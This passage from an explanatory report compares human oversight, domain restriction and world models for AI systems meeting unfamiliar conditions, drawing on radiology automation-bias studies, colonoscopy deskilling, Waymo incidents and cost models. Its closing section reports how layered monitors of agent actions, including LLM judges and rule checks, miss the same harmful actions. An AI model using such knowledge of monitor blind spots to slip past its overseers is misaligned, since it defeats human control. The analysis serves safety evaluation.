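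These cases show that some drivers fail to intervene, but not how often. Crash reports leave out the errors that drivers corrected in time, so nobody can calculate c from them.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Experiments can measure c directly because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

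| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is an estimate of c. Even the very experienced radiologists overcame fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The difference between the columns may overstate the harm, because the first column shows accuracy with correct advice, and these radiologists might have scored lower alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a real screening program, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice can sway experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

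Experience protected readers better in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. A false alarm from the AI reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

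An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but human review matters most in these cases.

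The cause may be advice in general more than machines in particular. In another experiment the review describes, doctors received the same wrong advice either from an AI system or, supposedly, from a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered about equally.

Trials of language models, which give longer and more fluent advice, have also found harm. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors could consult a language model while working through six written cases. Half received its normal answers, and the other half received answers with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so awareness of the risk did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

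*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted a response as biased if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. A match doesn't prove that the advice caused the error, because the trainee might have chosen the same wrong answer anyway. To tell whether it did, researchers need to know how often trainees make that mistake without advice.

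People can reject good advice as well. In a randomised trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases, against 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the doctors had been good at recognising when the model was right, they would have gained much more. The trial didn't test why they gained so little.

### People and AI together

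A supervisor's judgement is valuable if it improves on what the machine would have done alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 comparisons. To combine measures as different as accuracy and quality, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

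$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with both} - \text{average of the alternative}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with a correction for small samples. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

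| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely distinguish real reviews from fake ones has little basis for that judgement. This explanation fits the pattern, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

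Combinations of people and AI also lost accuracy on average when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For open-ended work such as writing, the average effect was positive (0.19), though not clearly different from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. The average effect was also positive in the three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, but with so few experiments, this could easily be chance.

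In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35), although only 171 comparisons included the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, and explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work or provide explanations may differ in other ways. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so they call for larger independent audits.

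These averages don't settle whether oversight is worthwhile. A person can be less accurate than a machine overall and still catch its worst errors, which matters more if one of those errors could kill someone. The experiments also mostly measured performance on ordinary cases, so few of them could show what people do when conditions change and a machine that usually outperforms them no longer does.

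### Colonoscopy after a spell with AI

Skill takes time to fade, so one-off experiments can't detect its loss. The best-known attempt to detect it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After that, whether the AI was on depended on the date of the examination.

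The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

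Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's marks and became less attentive without them. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

But more than the use of AI changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill within three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

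Another reason for caution is that in the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI on. This was below their earlier rate without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. A general change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill would mainly lower the rate without it. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, so the decline came from less advanced growths.

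In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
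| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. The inexperienced doctors' rate was higher after AI, but not significantly so once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The study doesn't rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

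Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors switched back and forth between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. For trainees, the effect could be positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors' independent work after training and reported better quality from those who had trained with AI, but six doctors are too few to settle the question.

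### Approving an agent's requests

Software agents have made it common again for a person to approve each step. A programming agent typically asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. In a study published a month earlier, the company found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

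This might equally mean that people stop paying attention as they get used to the agent, or that they learn to watch its progress and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving one harmless step after another. Both probably happen.

An approval rate doesn't show whether a user catches harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. One user refuses 70 requests, including all ten harmful ones. Another also refuses 70 but approves all ten harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 93%, but the first user caught every harmful request and the second caught none.

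The approval rate sets an upper limit on c if the share of harmful requests is known. If 10% of requests were harmful and users refused only 7%, they could have caught at most 70% of the harmful ones. When harmful requests are rarer than refusals, the limit is 100%, so the approval rate gives no information about c.

### The San Francisco blackout

Even attentive and skilled people can't help if too many systems need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, almost a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and many of them stopped at junctions or in the middle of them.

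Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. The city's mayor said that cars had blocked some emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

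This was a correlated failure, in which one cause affects many copies of a system at once. An invented example shows how quickly it can overwhelm a staff that is normally large enough. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask a question once every two hours, and an answer takes two minutes. The number of assistants who are busy at any time is, on average,

$$\text{requests per minute} \times \text{minutes per answer} = \frac{1{,}000}{120} \times 2 \approx 17$$

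The company employs 25 assistants, who can answer 750 requests an hour. If the cars' questions are independent, about 500 arrive each hour, give or take 22, which leaves a comfortable margin.

In a blackout, each car needs an answer every ten minutes. Keeping up would take 200 assistants, but the 25 on duty still answer only 750 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 80 minutes. The car drives for eight of those minutes, spends two getting its answer and waits for the other 70. Once the queue has built up, about 900 cars are standing still at any moment, even though every assistant works without a break and every answer is correct.

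Waymo has not published enough data to show how closely this matches what happened. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, lists other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labels them speculation. The outage may have cut the cars' wireless connection, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or the company may have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so answering requests in the wrong order could have prolonged the jam. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to be at fault. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

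Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars then request confirmation less often, which shortens the queue but is safe only if they seldom needed the confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging but limited evidence that they seldom did. By the rule of three, 7,000 independent crossings without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 2,300. But these crossings all took place on one day with the same software, and assistants had confirmed some of them.

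Smith also says that a car arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4 if it waits in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver wouldn't stop. A fallback that is harmless when one car uses it can block traffic across a city when hundreds use it at once.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to supervise it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, for the reasons above. He also found that the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency or the developer.

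The official may also have good reason not to intervene. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that agreeing with an AI can feel safer because someone who wrongly overrules it has to defend that choice.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review that case before the agency went ahead. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

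His argument is strongest where an algorithm would be unacceptable without a supervisor. It is weaker where the alternative is people working alone, because they also make errors and, in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses, did worse on average than people with AI. Demanding evidence that oversight works is reasonable in either case. It is harder to say whether anyone knows how to make oversight work, though there are several proposals.

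### Proposed remedies

Organisations could insert known errors into the work and record whether reviewers notice them. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Inserting errors would measure c directly and may also improve it, because errors would be less rare. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the number of targets people missed afterwards. That supports the idea, but the searchers were looking for objects, not checking an AI's reasoning. Inserted errors also take up time, and someone has to make sure that none reaches a patient or a customer.

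Reviewers could form their own opinion before they see the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it, and people disliked the designs that helped most. Forming an opinion first also takes up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. Radiologists in the MASAI trial were given a similar instruction, but the trial did not test its effect separately.

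A third proposal is to send fewer and better alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the cases, and 88% of its alerts were false, so staff had to check about eight alerts to find one real case. Reducing false alarms would save them time, but raising the alert threshold alone would make the program miss even more cases. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its agent to a sandbox, a restricted area in which it needs no permission, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Developers can therefore reduce the number of requests, but this result doesn't show that users judge the remaining ones better.

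People could also practise without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends scheduled periods with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The letter doesn't treat every loss of practice as harmful, since a doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps may spend more on examining the whole bowel. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, proposes sessions without AI for trainees but warns that the training guidelines now being written rest on little evidence. Practice without AI is a sensible precaution, but neither letter reports a trial showing how much is enough.

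Of these four remedies, independent first opinions have the most direct experimental support with AI, but that support comes from an experiment on choosing ingredients for meals. No study has yet shown that any of them keeps c high for years in ordinary work.

### Measuring what people catch

The most informative trial would take place in real workplaces and randomly assign reviewers to different arrangements, such as seeing the AI's answer first or only after giving their own. Researchers would insert known errors, including some that the AI makes with high confidence and some typical of changed conditions. They would also need a group of reviewers working without AI, to find out which errors people would have made anyway.

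The trial would need about 350 inserted errors under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in c from 60% to 70%, and more if reviewers differ greatly from one another. If errors made up one case in 1,000, as they might in a good system, reaching that number would take 350,000 cases per arrangement. Inserting errors into one case in 100 would cut this to 35,000, but reviewers might then be more alert than in normal work. Researchers could measure that effect by using both rates.

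The effect of AI on doctors' skills needs longer study. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Regular tests without AI, continued for several years, would show whether skills fade, whether they return and how much practice doctors need to keep them.

The equivalent for fleets is a drill. Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. A company could also send its assistants a simulated surge of requests without warning and publish how long the cars waited.

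## Which conditions favour each strategy

The three strategies have different kinds of costs, so which one is the best value can change when prices or volumes change, even if the technology stays the same.

### An example with three different winners

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 uses a year, of which 1% are unfamiliar (q). It fails on 20% of those (f), existing checks catch half of the failures in time (c), and each failure that gets through costs $10,000 (L). All these figures are invented, and they leave out failures on familiar cases. The yearly harm is

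$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) \times \$10{,}000 = \$10.0\text{m}$$

**Restriction.** The service adds the detector from the earlier example, which flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 3% of familiar ones. It refuses 37,700 uses, which at $50 each costs $1.9m. It still accepts 2,000 unfamiliar uses. Of these, 400 fail and 200 failures get through, costing $2.0m. The total cost is $3.9m.

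A world model costs a fixed $3m a year and halves f to 10%. That leaves 1,000 failures, of which 500 get through and cost $5.0m, bringing the total cost to $8.0m.

**Oversight.** People review every use at $2 each, which costs $2.0m and raises c, the share of failures caught, to 80%. The other 400 of the 2,000 failures cost $4.0m, bringing the total to $6.0m.

Restriction is the cheapest strategy here, but oversight becomes cheapest if a refusal costs $500, perhaps because the customer has to travel to another provider. The same 37,700 refusals then cost $18.9m, which makes restriction twice as expensive as doing nothing. If the service also grows tenfold, every cost grows with it except the $3m for the world model.

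| Yearly cost in $ millions | No remedy | Restriction | World model | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10.0 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| A refusal costs $500 | 10.0 | 20.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| A refusal costs $500, ten times the volume | 100.0 | 208.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 |

At the original volume, restriction is cheaper than oversight as long as a refusal costs less than about $106. The world model becomes cheaper than oversight at three million uses a year. With refusals at $50, however, restriction is cheaper than the world model at any volume, so growth alone would not have made the world model the cheapest strategy.

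Failures on familiar uses could also change the ranking. If the service also failed on 0.1% of familiar uses, with the same c and L, oversight would cost $8.0m and restriction $8.7m. Oversight would cost less because reviewers see every use and catch these failures too, while the detector lets nearly all familiar uses through.

### The figures that are hardest to know

A company can find what a review costs in its accounts. The loss from a refusal is harder to measure because customers bear much of it. The rates for unfamiliar cases are the hardest to estimate because developers have rarely or never observed such cases.

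If q were 0.1% instead of 1%, doing nothing would cost $1.0m, restriction $1.7m, oversight $2.4m and the world model $3.5m, so no remedy would be worth buying. Experts could estimate last year's q by examining a random sample of inputs, but a flood or a new scanner can multiply it overnight. When q is 1%, f, the share of failures the world model prevents, must be at least 30% to recover the model's $3m cost, and few experiments isolate how much a world model contributes.

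The assumed rise in c to 80% is probably the least well-supported figure. If reviewers raised c only to 60%, review would save exactly what it cost. To match restriction, they would have to raise it to 91%. In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists resisted fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Outsiders know even less about systems in use. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's inquiry disclosed how often their remote assistants intervene.

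An average loss can also be misleading when a few failures are far worse than the rest. If one failure in 1,000 costs an extra $10m, the true L is $20,000 instead of $10,000. But a company that had seen 200 failures would have an 82% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones.

In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal new kinds of failure before anyone is hurt. Some near misses are hard to recognise. If a pedestrian jumps clear of a car, the car's log may show that it kept the required two metres away. To tell that the car was at fault, a reviewer has to ask what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

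### Seven conditions

| Condition | Strategy it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can observe the boundary directly | Restriction | A map or a thermometer can keep a system within its limits without a learned detector, which would make errors of its own. |
| Refusing is cheap | Restriction | Even a good detector refuses many familiar cases, and their combined cost can exceed the harm it prevents. |
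| The system can wait for help | Oversight | A person can prevent harm only if they understand the case before the system has to act. |
| A person can see the error | Oversight | A reviewer who sees only a plausible answer has no basis for rejecting it. |
| Volume is high | World model | Much of its cost is fixed, whereas the cost of refusals and reviews grows with every use. |
| People understand the mechanisms well | World model | They can build in the right rules, or at least check the rules that the model has learned. |
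| Many copies meet the same novelty at once | Restriction | One instruction can withdraw a whole fleet, but a wave of questions can overwhelm the staff, and a wrong world model is wrong in every copy. |

Some conditions can make a strategy unworkable, however little it costs. A remote reviewer can't help if the system must act within a second. Restricting the system to a particular domain doesn't work either if nobody can tell where that domain ends.

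All seven conditions can also be unfavourable at once. The remaining choices are to reduce L, for example by making the system slower or giving it less power, or not to use the system.

### Eye screening

Eye screening should rely mainly on restricting the domain, with human oversight in support. Clinic staff can check most of the restrictions themselves, since they know which camera they have and can ask about earlier diagnoses. IDx-DR also gave no result for images that it could not assess. Patients who can't be screened this way are usually referred to a specialist, and diabetic eye disease generally develops slowly enough for them to wait for an appointment.

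Staff can't so easily tell whether their patients resemble those in the training data. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often have trouble when used at another hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Training keeps the average error low partly by allowing more errors on cases that are rare in the training data, so the error rate rises where those cases are common. Checking image quality doesn't help, because the photographs may be sharp.

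Specialists should therefore re-examine a random sample of the patients the system clears, because otherwise nobody would look for the disease it missed. If 2% of cleared patients had the disease, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one of them. This review can't prevent the first errors, but it often reveals them early enough to recall the affected patients before they lose their sight.

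The order could reverse in places like the Thai clinics, where a referral could take a day of travel. Human oversight should come first there if a specialist could read the doubtful photographs remotely, because many patients would then avoid the journey.

### Robotaxis on city streets

Domain restriction should also be the main strategy for self-driving cars on city streets, with remote assistance as support. A car can check its position against a map, and at low speeds it can often stop and wait when it meets a situation it can't handle.

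Remote assistance can support a restricted domain but not replace it, because a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres in the five seconds an assistant might take to look and reply. Faster connections would barely help, because the delay they would reduce is already short. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad.

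Assistants can also make mistakes. Every company in Senator Markey's inquiry claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

During the blackout in San Francisco, many cars needed human help at the same time. The operator should set a maximum length for the queue of help requests in advance, and take cars off the road when the queue reaches it, so that it relies on restriction when human oversight is overloaded.

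### Robotaxis on freeways

On freeways the domain restriction has to be stricter, and a world model should support it. At 65 mph, a car covers 145 metres in five seconds. Collisions there are more severe, according to Waymo's Pierre Kreitmann (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Stopping in a lane to wait for advice can also cause a crash.

Nobody outside the car can help in time, so the car has to predict what could happen as a result of its own uncertainty. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may allow it to recognise the object. Developers can also use a world model to simulate closures that their cars have rarely encountered. There is no public evidence yet that either use would have kept Waymo's cars out of construction zones,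 so a world model is not a reason to lift the restriction.

Until self-driving cars can reliably detect closures, it is better to keep them off freeways altogether than only out of freeway construction zones. The broader restriction excludes a lot of safe driving, but any car with a map can follow it. To avoid only construction zones, a car has to recognise them or receive notice of closures in advance. Waymo tried this narrower restriction after its incidents in the spring, and three of its cars still entered a closure in November.

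Restricting a system's domain does reduce its value. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, and quotes Koopman's view that airport trips are "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". But a passenger can still reach San Francisco's airport on ordinary streets. The trip is slower without the freeway, but that is a much smaller loss than refusing the passenger altogether.

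Regulators can't wait for enough data on deaths to judge whether the cars are safe enough to return. Dietterich gives one death per 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours without a death. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, so it would need about 87 years, even if it drove every mile on freeways at 60 mph.

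Entries into closed lanes are much more frequent, so they are a more practical measure. Waymo says its cars drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, on all kinds of road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. One failure in 10,000 would mean roughly one every day. CBS News reports that Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, and those tests can show how often the cars enter closed lanes, with less risk to road workers.

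### A coding agent with access to live systems

For a coding agent, the main safeguard should be limits on its permissions, supported by human oversight. Like the refund agent, it has no clear operating domain, but the company can limit the damage the agent could do, for example by denying it access to the backups.

In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) say that techniques for bounding a system's behaviour could support the strong claim that anything it does within the bounds is safe, but that such claims rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate. For instance, someone might assume that letting a system edit a settings file is harmless, without knowing that one of the settings switches off a service.

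The agent can usually wait, so a person can approve its most dangerous actions before it takes them. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 can't be undone. At two minutes each, approving those 100 would take 3.3 hours, while approving all 10,000 would take 333 hours. The reviewer is also more likely to read each request if there are only 100. For the other actions, the company can rely on later review and a tested way of undoing changes.

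Human approval works less well when the reviewer can't see the potential damage from the request. A short, correct-looking command can be disastrous because of what else is running at the time. A full copy of the live system helps because it serves as a world model where the agent can try the command first. The copy can still mislead if it lacks the real system's traffic or data.

### A robot in a warehouse

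A warehouse robot that picks up varied goods is the best candidate of the four for a world model. The National Academies describe a robot whose success at grasping drops drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper. Engineers understand weight, friction and grip well, and the robot can practise safely on most goods.

Suppose a warehouse's robots make ten million picks a year, 10% of them involving unfamiliar items, and fail on 20% of those. If each failure costs $2 because a worker has to walk over and pick up the item, the total is $400,000 a year. Refusing unfamiliar items would save nothing, since a worker would still have to pick them up. A world model that halves the failure rate would save $200,000 a year. If the model costs $3m a year, that is far too little to justify it for one warehouse, but the total savings would exceed the cost for a supplier serving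 more than 15 such warehouses.

The evidence for such a world model is still limited. A robot arm controlled by V-JEPA 2 failed at least one in five pick-and-place trials with each object, which is far too often for a busy warehouse. A business that handles only a few kinds of box may do better with a robot restricted to those kinds.

The world model should be combined with restriction in any case, because the robot might hit a person. L would then be far higher than $2, and the boundary is easy to observe. A gate can cut the robot's power when someone opens it, even if the robot hasn't predicted where that person will go.

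### When layers fail together

All of these arrangements rely on a second layer to catch what the first one misses, but that layer can cost more than it saves. In the original example, restriction leaves 400 failures, of which existing checks catch half. Reviewing all 962,300 accepted uses would cost another $1.9m. If this raised the share caught, c, to 80%, it would stop 120 more failures and save $1.2m. The review would pay for itself only if L, the loss from each uncaught failure, were above about $16,000.

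That calculation also assumes that the reviewers do as well on the failures that remain after the detector as they do on others. If two layers each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, together they miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1%. If they always miss the same failures, together they miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. In general, for layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂,

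$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \varphi \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where φ is the correlation between their misses. For the two layers above, this is 1% plus 9% times φ.

A shared cause can easily produce such a correlation. Suppose both layers use the same camera, and dirt on its lens makes them both miss 5% of failures. If each layer also independently misses 5.3% of the rest, each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 5.3%. With a clean lens, they would together miss only 0.3%. If bad weather made the lens dirty for 20% of failures, they would together miss about 20%. Tests in good weather would therefore greatly underestimate how often the combination misses failures in bad weather.

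The more layers of protection an argument for safety relies on, the more it matters whether those layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques for keeping advanced AI from causing harm with seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how correlated the techniques' failures are.

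Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested software that checks an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. The test included 560 actions that the checks should block. One layer used 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Combination | Each layer alone misses | Predicted if independent | Both miss |
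|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The judges' result corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. On their own, the fixed rules were worse than a judge, but they were much more useful as a second layer. Yang also found that adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A company that compares checks only by their individual accuracy can therefore buy one that adds little to the checks it already has.

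The judges' verdicts may coincide because some actions are hard to assess, but Yang could not separate this from other causes. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from outside the areas they were written for. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks, so the results provide little evidence of how the checks would perform against a determined attacker.

Software engineers already had reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected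 if their failures were independent.

Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the number would have fallen below one. Layers can therefore remove two thirds of failures even when they are far from independent, but a safety case that multiplied their failure rates would underestimate failures by a factor of several hundred.

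Using different models reduces shared errors to some extent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, but less than 30% when all five came from the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when AI models from the same source write, protect and test software, no stage is well placed to find the defects they all overlook. A company with a coding agent should therefore not rely on a second copy of the same model to check the agent's work.

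People and machines can fail for the same reasons too. A radiologist who decides before seeing the program's answer can't copy its mistakes, but both may still miss a cancer on a blurred image.

To measure how often layers miss the same failures, testers can insert known failures into the whole system and record which layers catch each one. With 300 failures and two layers that each miss 10%, testers would expect both layers to miss about three if their misses were independent, and 30 if they always missed the same ones. The tests should include blurred images, unfamiliar tools and sudden surges of requests, because these conditions are the most likely to make several layers fail at once.
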